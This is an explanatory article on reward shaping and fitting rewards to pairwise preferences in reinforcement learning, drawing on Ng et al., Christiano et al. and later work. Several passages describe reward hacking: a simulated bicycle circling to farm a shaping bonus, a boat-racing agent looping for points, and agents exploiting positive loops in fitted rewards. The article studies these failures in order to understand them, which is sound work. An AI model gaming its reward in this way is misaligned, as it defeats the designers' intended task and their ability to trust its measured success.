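# Learning reward shaping signals from pairwise preferences in reinforcement learning

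## The true reward, the learned reward and pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it learns to act in ways that increase the reward it receives. The reward defines the task, and it also has to guide learning. If a robot receives 1 once a drawer is open and 0 at every other moment, the reward specifies the goal correctly but gives the robot almost nothing to learn from.

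Designers can give such a robot a second reward, for example by collecting comparisons (judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better) and fitting a function to them that gives the preferred behaviour a higher score. The robot then trains on this *learned reward*, either alongside the original or in place of it. The original is the *true reward*, which designers use to judge the robot's success at the end. A learned reward can make learning much faster, but it can also teach the robot the wrong task.

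### Returns, and rewards that come late

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero or negative. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually get less weight, so the sum becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, and an optimal policy makes this value as high as possible in every state.

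*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an early agent of this kind, which learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The state consisted of the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. The agent could twist the handlebars and shift its weight. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

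Randløv also explains why this takes so long. Suppose the agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and the bicycle falls. One of those turns may have caused the fall, and another may have been a good correction that came too late, but the agent receives the same penalty whichever turn was at fault. Working out which earlier actions earned a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the delay grows. In chess, Randløv's example of a delayed reward, the agent would get no reward until the end of the game, and would then have to divide the credit or blame for a single win, loss or draw among all its moves.

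A sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere, adds a problem that the agent faces before credit assignment. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, consider tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Every failed attempt then has the same return, so until the agent reaches the goal by chance, it has no grounds for preferring one failure to another. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row between two options, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

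### Reward shaping and the circling bicycle

Reward shaping means changing the training reward to speed up learning of the same task, for instance by rewarding the agent for progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the bonus, but is evaluated on R alone. The best behaviour under R + F should still be the best under R, and R + F should be easier to learn from. Bahrpeyma notes that theorists have good answers about the first requirement but only scattered results about the second.

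A hand-designed shaping reward can fail badly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, and heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

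This is a case of reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides that quotes the bicycle passage, gives a simple numerical example. A row of four positions leads to a goal worth 100, and each step along the row gives a reward of −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar problem in a boat-racing game, where a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track made going round in circles the best policy.

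### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle bonus rewarded progress but did not penalize losing it. Suppose instead that the positions in Klassen's row have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus for a step is the change in score. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so shuttling back and forth loses 2 per round trip, as it did without a bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general result. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a score, the *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the bonus

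F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies of the task stay the same, whatever Φ is. The reason is that the bonuses along any path cancel. Discount them and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), which the second cancels with −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If every state that ends an episode has potential zero, this reduces to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. (In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero anyway, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same constant, so a policy that was better than another before shaping is still better by the same margin.

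For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent walks along a small corridor from A through B and C to the goal. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the goal's potential is 0 because the episode ends there.

| Step | Bonus | Discount | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0.81 | −0.486 |

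The contributions sum to zero because the last step cancels the positive contributions from the first two. A detour from A to B and back also adds nothing, since it contributes 0.27 and then 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27.

By contrast, the agent in the same corridor could receive a flat bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back, and a true reward of 1 at the goal. Walking straight to the goal then gives a return of about 2.17, including bonuses, while shuttling between A and B forever gives about 2.63. An agent that learns the optimal policy will therefore never reach the goal, which is the same problem as the circling bicycle, and it occurs here even with discounting.

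A bonus that always sums to the same constant can still help an agent learn because of when it arrives. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state. In the corridor those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With them as potentials, reward and bonus together come to exactly 0 for every correct step, while a step back from B to A immediately gives −0.171. The agent can then detect a wrong move without waiting to reach the goal, so credit assignment shrinks to a single step. Anyone who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, but a rough guess at them can still be useful. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2003 result by Wiewiora about Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect there as starting the table with Φ(s) already filled in, at least for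 agents that choose by comparing the entries for one state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much the agent gains depends on its initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the reward. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show this for that task.

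### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In a grid world, a potential or other shaping bonus can be based on the distance to the goal. For a robot that sees a drawer through a camera, no such formula is available, and writing one takes expert knowledge and a lot of engineering. But almost anyone can look at two pictures and tell in which one the drawer is closer to open.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method for turning such judgements into a reward, and Müller and Kudenko still follow its general structure. The method compares *clips*, which are short stretches of the agent's observations and actions, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. A *labeller* sees two clips and picks the better one, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is not used. The labeller may be a person,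 an AI model or a rule based on the true reward.

A neural network, the learned reward, gives a number to every step, and the sum of those numbers over a clip is the clip's score. Write S(A) and S(B) for the scores of two clips. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise preferences, turns them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)].

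Dividing through by exp S(A) gives P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))], an S-shaped logistic curve that depends only on the difference between the scores. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

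Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A),

where μ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B and ½ for a tie, and the logarithm is the natural one. Say that clip A has a summed learned reward of 2 and clip B a sum of 1. The difference is 1, and the model puts the probability of A at 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The correction to the network differs in the same way. For this loss, the pull on the gap between the two scores equals the difference between the label and the predicted probability, so agreement widens the gap with a force of 0.27 and disagreement narrows it with a force of 0.73.

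People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the clips are very different. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. When two clips' scores differ by 10, this assumption lowers the loss for a mistaken label from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake is less likely to distort what the network has learned.

Each label applies to a whole clip, so the network must infer which steps deserve the credit. It can do this only because it sees many pairs, in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. The credit assignment problem therefore remains, but it covers a clip of a second or two instead of the agent's full episode, so there are far fewer steps to consider.

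The comparisons also don't determine the learned reward's additive constant. Adding 5 to the learned reward at every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the predictions and the loss don't change. The agent's behaviour may still change a great deal. In a task that ends at the goal, an extra 5 per step rewards the agent for not reaching it. Christiano and colleagues fix the constant by rescaling the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. This is a sensible convention, but it isn't derived from the labels. It matters most when the learned reward is used alongside a true reward that has its own units.

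### When a true reward already exists

Most work on learning from preferences addresses tasks for which no true reward is available. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward. The comparisons then define the task, and only further human judgement can reveal errors in the learned reward.

When a true reward is available, the comparisons only need to improve *sample efficiency*, meaning they help the agent reach a high true return in fewer environment steps. Failure is then much easier to see, because we can train one agent with the learned reward and another without it, and compare their true returns. The 2017 paper already touches on this use when it remarks that human feedback could outperform the real reward on some tasks because it "might provide a better-shaped reward".

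An agent that has both rewards can use the learned one in four main ways:

- Replace the true reward: the agent trains on the learned reward alone, and the true reward serves only to measure the result.
- Add to it: the agent trains on the true reward plus some multiple of the learned one.
- Turn it into a potential: the learned reward scores states, and the agent receives the discounted change in that score on top of the true reward.
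- Steer exploration only: the learned reward influences which actions the agent tries, while the agent learns what is good from the true reward alone.

The harm a mistaken label does depends on how the learned reward is used. If the learned reward replaces the true one, the mistake becomes part of the task. If the two are added together, the agent may find a loop that keeps earning reward, as the bicycle agent did. Müller and Kudenko use a potential because they label pairs of images with small, inexpensive vision-language models (AI models that take both pictures and text), which make more mistakes than large ones. They argue that in a potential, those mistakes can only reduce the gain in learning speed. This is true of optimal policies, but real training runs stop long before finding one is guaranteed, and a potential that steers the agent the wrong way for long enough can still leave it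 worse off when training ends.

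## When a learned reward is easier to learn from than the true one

A designer whose agent learns slowly should find out why before collecting any comparisons. The agent may never come across a reward, or it may get rewards but be unable to tell which actions earned them. There may also be a problem that no reward can fix, such as a camera that doesn't show the drawer handle or a wrong learning rate. A learned reward might help only in the first two cases.

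A rare reward can be much harder to learn from than a late one, although the agent sees mostly zeros during training in both cases. In the earlier task of 20 two-way choices, only a perfect run earns a reward, and a random agent makes one about once in a million attempts. Suppose instead that each correct choice earns one point and the agent receives the total at the end. A random agent then scores about 10, and runs that open with the right choice score one point more on average than runs that open with the wrong one. The other 19 choices add random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so detecting the difference takes a hundred or so runs of each kind. If the agent received each point immediately, it would see the difference on the first try. The delay therefore adds hundreds of episodes, compared with the roughly one million needed to find the rare reward.

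Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned this contrast into a measure of difficulty. It is based on a simple algorithm that, at each point, tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes the episode with random actions m times for each sequence, and picks the action that led to the highest average return. With A actions to choose from, the *effective horizon* is k + log_A m, minimized over the values of k and m for which the algorithm works. The number of steps the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is about as long as the episode if only one sequence of actions earns reward, but short if every correct action does, even when all the reward arrives at the end.

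Laidlaw and colleagues computed this measure for 155 deterministic tasks taken from Atari games, Procgen levels and grid puzzles. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps needed by PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They then used potentials to make 77 shaped versions of the 33 grid puzzles, and tried to predict how much the shaping would change learning time. The correlations were weaker, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another standard algorithm. Some older measures ignore the reward, so they predict that shaping changes nothing. That prediction was off by a median factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so shaping typically changed the number of steps by less than a factor of two.

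Calculating an effective horizon requires a complete table of the task's states, which a robot designer won't have. A rougher check is to run an untrained agent for a few thousand episodes and look at the returns. If they are all the same, the agent isn't finding the reward, and any comparisons will have to add information that the true reward doesn't provide. If the returns vary but training doesn't improve them, the cause could be credit assignment or a fault in the network or its settings. If the agent also fails on an easy version of the task with a hand-written reward at every step, the fault is probably in the network or its settings.

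### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks with no true reward. To test it, they hid the true reward of standard tasks from the agent and compared its performance with that of ordinary reinforcement learning. They hoped to do nearly as well, but on a few tasks they did better.

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent acted and learned from the current version of the learned reward. The second picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a labeller, and the third refitted the learned reward to the labels collected so far. The human labellers were mostly contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per pair. For comparison, the researchers also used *synthetic* labels, produced by a rule that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

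The first eight tasks were simulated robotics problems such as balancing a pole, hopping and running. With 700 synthetic labels, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents on average over five runs, although their training tended to be less stable.

This is odd, because the synthetic labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. The true reward was also dense, a simple function of distances, positions and velocities that the agent received at every step. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", since the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. For example, a crouch that regularly comes before a good jump will appear in many of the preferred clips and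 so receive some reward itself. This explanation is plausible, but they qualify it with "perhaps", and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shaping from that of other differences between the two set-ups, such as the rescaling of the learned reward.

On most of the robotics tasks, human labels were at best as efficient as synthetic ones and at worst half as efficient. But on Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run to the right, 700 human labels clearly beat the synthetic ones. This is probably because the contractors were following instructions to prefer the clip in which the robot was standing upright, then the one in which its body was higher, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The human labels therefore shaped the reward, but much of that shaping came from whoever wrote the instructions, who already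 knew that the robot has to stand in order to run.

The racing game Enduro is the clearest case of a reward that the agent rarely finds, because the player scores by passing cars and random driving seldom gets past one. A3C, the algorithm the researchers used for Atari games (in a variant called A2C), therefore learns poorly from the score. Synthetic labels based on the score were just as hard to learn from. But human labellers tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed A3C.

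Christiano and colleagues qualify that result by noting that the agent did about as well as DQN, which learns from the game score. Switching to DQN would therefore have given roughly the same improvement as thousands of human comparisons.

The method did less well in the other six Atari games. With 3,300 synthetic labels, it matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it eventually came near that level, but more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never reached that level, though the agents improved a good deal. Human labels were usually as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only as good as a synthetic set 40% smaller. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing in that game.

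Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results for the alternatives are averages of three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between random seeds, so the Ant and Enduro gains could be partly luck. They are still credible because both have the same obvious mechanism: the labellers gave credit for something useful that the true reward undervalued or left out. The gain with 1,400 synthetic labels rests on more runs, but it is small and nobody had predicted it.

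### Judging by regret instead of reward

The Enduro labellers did not follow their instructions exactly. Christiano and colleagues had asked the contractors to judge only the events in the clip, but labellers who prefer a clip in which the car is about to pass another are also considering where the clip leaves the agent. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens to a learned reward when people judge this way.

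The usual method assumes that labellers compare *partial returns*, the sum of the true reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues give an example where this assumption seems wrong. Each step has a reward of −1, and two clips last two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2. The agent makes the best possible moves in one clip but ends up further from where it should be in the other. The partial-return model predicts that labellers will be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first clip.

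In the alternative model, labellers compare *regret*, which is how much worse the agent's choices were than the best available ones. Write V*(s) for the value of state s under optimal play. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a step from s to s′ with reward r is

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)].

Suppose the agent is 5 steps from the goal, so V* is −5, and it walks two steps away. It receives a reward of −2 for those steps and ends up 7 steps from the goal, where V* is −7. The total is −9, so its regret is 4. Two steps towards the goal would also have given a reward of −2, but would have left the agent 3 steps away, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0.

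A related quantity is the *optimal advantage*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally from then on. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. It is simply regret with the sign reversed, so the regret model of preferences becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of A* over clip 1 − sum of A* over clip 2).

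This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with A* in place of the reward. The fitting procedure is the same whether the per-step values are rewards or advantages. So if labellers judge by regret, the network trained as a reward function will approximate the optimal advantage function.

The optimal advantage happens to be a very good reward. Potential-based shaping with V* as the potential gives the reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Averaged over the possible next states, the first two terms equal Q*(s, a), so the shaped reward averages to Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the advantage. In the corridor example from the previous section, the 0 for a correct step and the −0.171 for a step back were the advantages of those actions. Because the best reward in any state is 0, the best return from any state is also 0, and the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward,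 whatever the discount factor.

Knox and colleagues cite their own 2022 work, in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than the partial-return model did. That makes the argument relevant to Ant and Enduro, although Christiano and colleagues did not check how their contractors made their judgments. The argument can't explain the gain from 1,400 synthetic labels, because the rule that produced those labels compared partial returns.

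Knox and colleagues tested the speed-up on 100 randomly generated gridworlds. The agent lost 1 point of reward per step, passed obstacles and small rewards on the way, and finished at a success or failure square. For each world, they fitted an advantage function to 100,000 error-free comparisons generated from regret. They then ran Q-learning, which learned fastest when the reward was the exact advantage, next fastest with the fitted advantage and slowest with the true reward. Both differences were statistically significant.

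The conditions favored the fitted advantage. Even the largest world, with 150 squares and four actions, had more than 160 comparisons for every combination of square and action. The researchers tuned the Q-learning settings on ten of the fitted advantage functions and used one random seed per task. Q-learning also started with a table of zeros, and zero is already the correct value for every optimal action under the exact advantage. The experiment confirms that a nearly perfect advantage function speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that a few hundred human comparisons would produce one.

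Labellers may not need to have optimal play in mind. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper motivated by the training of language models, proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step-by-step reward. This again follows from potential-based shaping, because a policy's advantage is the true reward shaped with that policy's own values, and shaping with any potential does not change the optimal policies. A labeller could therefore judge each move against what an average player would do, and the resulting reward would still have the same optimal policies as the true one.

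The same paper warns against using Q-values as rewards. In the corridor, for example, with γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values of the three correct steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and stepping back from B to A has a Q-value of 0.729. An agent rewarded with these values would get a return of 2.43 for walking to the goal and about 7.7 for moving back and forth between A and B forever. Subtracting the value of the current state, which turns the Q-value into an advantage, removes the incentive to move back and forth.

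### A bias towards or against ending the episode

All of this assumes a correct advantage function. In a fitted one, the best action in a state may score 0.1 or −0.2 instead of 0. Such small errors can matter a great deal in tasks where the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends.

Knox and colleagues traced the effect to loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating any loop with a positive total instead of finishing the episode. For example, if the fitted function gives 0.1 for moving from one square to its neighbour and 0.1 for moving back, the agent earns 0.2 per lap. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish the episode even in a task where it should keep going.

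To check this, they compared two ways of using the same fitted function. One agent treated it as a reward and maximized the long-run total. The other took the highest-scoring action in each state, which makes loops irrelevant. If the loop rule is right, the first agent should do worse than the second when its bias works against the task, and at least as well when the bias suits the task. They did 1,080 runs in 90 tiny gridworlds, varying the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips and whether the labels were noisy. The two agents' returns differed in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

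The bias was rare here, but where the two agents differed, the best loop nearly always predicted which would do better. However, Knox and colleagues found this rule by studying 90 small gridworlds and seem to have tested it on the same 90. They also don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given task, so a designer can't easily tell in advance which way an agent will be biased.

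The designer can partly fix this by adding extra steps to the recording after an episode ends, in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at 0, and including some of these padded clips in the comparisons. Ordinary comparisons leave an additive constant in the learned reward undetermined. But if a clip of three real steps is compared with a clip of one real step and two padding steps, adding a constant c to the learned reward changes the difference between the two sums by 2c, so the labels help determine c. In 30 of the gridworlds, padding moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Agents that used the fitted function as a reward performed poorly without padding.

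The 2017 experiments avoided the problem. Christiano and colleagues removed all endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over, and used penalties instead. They did so because such endings reveal information about the task, but it also meant that their agents could gain nothing by hurrying or delaying the end of an episode. A designer with a sparse true reward often does face the problem, because opening the drawer usually ends the episode.

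Knox and colleagues also object to using the fitted function as a reward at all. If it is an advantage function, the agent should just take the highest-scoring action in each state. Further reinforcement learning would use computation and environment steps to find a policy that the function already provides, and would expose the agent to the loop problem.

This is hard to answer for a designer who has only comparisons and trusts them, at least when there are few actions to choose from. (Finding the highest-scoring action is easy with four moves and much harder when an action is a whole paragraph of text.) It is easier to answer when a true reward is available. An agent that acts greedily on the fitted function will repeat every mistake in it for as long as it runs, but an agent that also trains on the true reward may get evidence that the labels were wrong.

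### How much a rough guess can save

A designer can only approximate the optimal values, so theorists have studied how much an approximation helps. Bahrpeyma traces one early answer to Laud and DeJong, who in 2003 described shaping as a way to shorten the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that helps evaluate it. When this horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the total number of states.

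*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows that a potential close to V* reduces the work of value iteration, a method that computes optimal values by sweeping repeatedly through a known model of the task. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so starting with a smaller error means fewer sweeps. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a potential that cuts the initial error to a tenth saves 22 sweeps. This result is about computation, and an agent that has to discover how its environment works may not save a matching number of steps.

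They also show that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions with higher returns, a potential has the same effect as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the return to make the adjustments less noisy. PPO and A3C already learn a baseline during training. A potential can still help them early on, while that baseline is poor, but the benefit should shrink as the baseline improves.

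The most detailed account of how reward shaping reduces the experience an agent needs is *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022). It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The bonus has to be large enough to allow for an untried action being extremely good, so the algorithm explores almost everywhere. The paper adds a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than β times the estimate. The modified algorithm uses the estimate to scale down the bonuses and caps its own value for each state at β times the estimate.

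Suppose the agent is at a fork where the optimal value is 0.9, and the right-hand path leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.3. If β is 2, that state can be worth at most 0.6. Once the agent has gone right often enough to be sure where the path leads, it can abandon that path and everything that can only be reached through it. If β is 4, the state could be worth up to 1.2, so the agent has to explore the right-hand side. The limit on the number of visits to a bad path grows with the inverse square of the gap between the optimal value and the most the path could be worth, so halving the gap quadruples the limit.

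Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by the total return that the agent loses during training compared with optimal play. (This is also called regret, but it covers the whole of training and not a single clip.) The main term in their upper bound is proportional to

H × β × (largest estimate) × √(remaining states × actions × episodes),

where H is the length of an episode and the remaining states are those that the estimates can't rule out. Ruling out half the states lowers this term by only about 30%, so shaping has to eliminate most of the state space to make a dramatic difference in this way. The factor "β × largest estimate" can save more. In the corresponding bound for plain UCBVI, a second H stands in its place. In a task with 50 steps and a single reward of 1, that replaces 50 with at most 1.5 if β is 1.5. However, a designer could get most of that particular saving just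 by telling the algorithm that no return exceeds 1, without any state-by-state guesses.

In their maze experiments, the effect of shaping depended heavily on the task. In a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle with the goal on the left and many useless states on the right, shaping helped a lot because it quickly ruled out the right-hand side. The gains were much smaller in a single corridor, where there was nothing to rule out. Errors in the estimates did little harm in an open grid until they became very large. In the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor estimates along those paths slowed learning considerably.

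These estimates were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, so their errors were controlled. Nothing guarantees that scores fitted to comparisons will have similarly controlled errors. These scores also have no natural units, so no value of β applies to them until someone has calibrated them against true returns. Gupta and colleagues choose β during training by running several candidate values and favouring those that lead to higher returns. When the errors were moderate, this worked about as well as knowing β in advance. A designer with a true reward could use the same method, since it requires only the returns.

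Later work tries to learn the estimates from recorded episodes. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, compute separate upper and lower bounds on each state's value, and prove that the regret of later online learning depends on how far apart the bounds are. In small simulated tasks, their method had substantially lower regret than plain UCBVI. But the proof assumes that the recorded data cover every state. Such data would already include visits to the goal, so the method is of little help to a designer whose agent has never reached it.

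*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives potentials from recorded behaviour and adds them to a version of Q-learning with exploration bonuses. Shaping makes the regret bound grow much more slowly with episode length for actions that the potentials can show to be poor, and leaves it unchanged for the others. As in the mazes, shaping helps by reducing how much the agent has to explore.

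These bounds don't cover the large neural networks that most agents now use, where implementation details can decide whether shaping helps. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential affects how fast agents learn, although in theory it makes no difference. For example, if γ = 0.99 and a step raises the potential from 10 to 10.05, the bonus is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05, so the agent receives a penalty for making progress. If every potential were 10 lower, the same step would give a bonus of about +0.05. An agent whose initial estimates are all zero will at first avoid the step with the original potentials and repeat it with the lower ones, even though the optimal policy is the same. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2023 method called behaviour-alignment rewards, whose developers identified settings in which potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance.

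## Generating comparisons from the true reward itself

Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels based on the true reward to test their method cheaply. When the true reward is available, a designer can also use such labels for real training. The program then compares the agent's runs, so no person or AI model has to watch them.

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, built a training method called SORS on this idea. It compares trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run, and works in a loop:

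1. The agent acts at random for 2,000 steps, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program draws pairs of trajectories from the store and labels the one with the higher true return as better.
3. It fits the learned reward to these labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, and its new trajectories go into the store.
5. After every 1,000 steps in the environment, the program repeats the labelling and fitting, with 100 updates of ten pairs each.

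The loss formula counts a tie as a win for the second trajectory in the pair. If the program draws pairs in random order, each tied trajectory wins about half the time, which pulls their scores together. To keep the learned reward stable, Memarian and colleagues average four networks and limit the size of their outputs. They decided against using the learned reward as a potential because they expected its effect to fade during training.

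The researchers tested SORS on six movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. These tasks normally give the true reward at every step, but the researchers gave the accumulated sum every 20 steps, or at the end of the episode if that came first. One agent trained on this delayed reward, one on the original dense reward and one with SORS. All three used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and each trained for a million steps with five random seeds.

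SORS learned faster than the delayed-reward agent on all six tasks. It roughly matched the dense-reward agent in speed and final performance on every task except HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer it ended with a better policy.

These rewards were delayed but not rare. Even a robot that moves at random earns slightly more in some runs than in others, so SORS could rank runs from the beginning.

### Why the order of returns can be enough

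SORS discards the size of each return and keeps only the order. Memarian and colleagues prove that this can be enough to preserve the task. Take two reward functions, r and r′, and write R(τ) and R′(τ) for the returns they give to a trajectory τ. Suppose they put all trajectories in the same order, so that for any two of them

R(τ₁) ≤ R(τ₂) exactly when R′(τ₁) ≤ R′(τ₂).

If the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state always leads to the same next state, r and r′ have the same optimal policies.

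The proof uses the fact that, in a deterministic environment, the agent can produce any possible trajectory by choosing the right actions. The value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally is therefore the return of the best trajectory that starts that way. Call this trajectory τ(a). Since r′ ranks trajectories in the same order as r, τ(a) is also the best such trajectory under r′. If a is optimal under r, then R(τ(a)) ≥ R(τ(b)) for every alternative b. The shared order gives R′(τ(a)) ≥ R′(τ(b)), so a is also optimal under r′. Swapping r and r′ proves the converse.

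The condition is very strict for sparse rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Memarian and colleagues' definition covers trajectories of every length, and all failures have a true return of 0. Adding another unsuccessful step to a failure must therefore leave its return under r′ unchanged, so that step must earn 0. Only rescaled copies of the true reward meet the condition, and they are just as sparse.

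More shaped rewards meet the condition if we compare only complete episodes from a fixed start. Potential-based shaping then meets it, because it shifts every return by the same constant. So does removing the delay from a delayed reward, if there is no discounting, because each episode's total stays the same. But a designer with a sparse reward would most like a shaped reward that gives some failed episodes higher totals than others, and that still breaks the condition. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

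The theorem can fail when outcomes are random, even if the order of returns is perfect. Suppose one action gives a certain return of 1, while another gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The second action is better because its average return is 1.5. If we change the 3 to 1.2, the order stays the same, but the second action's average falls to 0.6, so the first action becomes the better choice. The proof fails because the agent can't choose which trajectory it gets. It can only choose between average returns, which depend on how far apart the returns are.

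Comparisons give some information about how far apart rewards are when a trajectory contains several of them. If a run with a single reward of 3 beats a run with two rewards of 1, the larger reward must be worth more than twice the smaller one. But in the gamble, each run contains only one reward, so comparisons show only the order of the rewards. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the six tasks didn't test this weakness.

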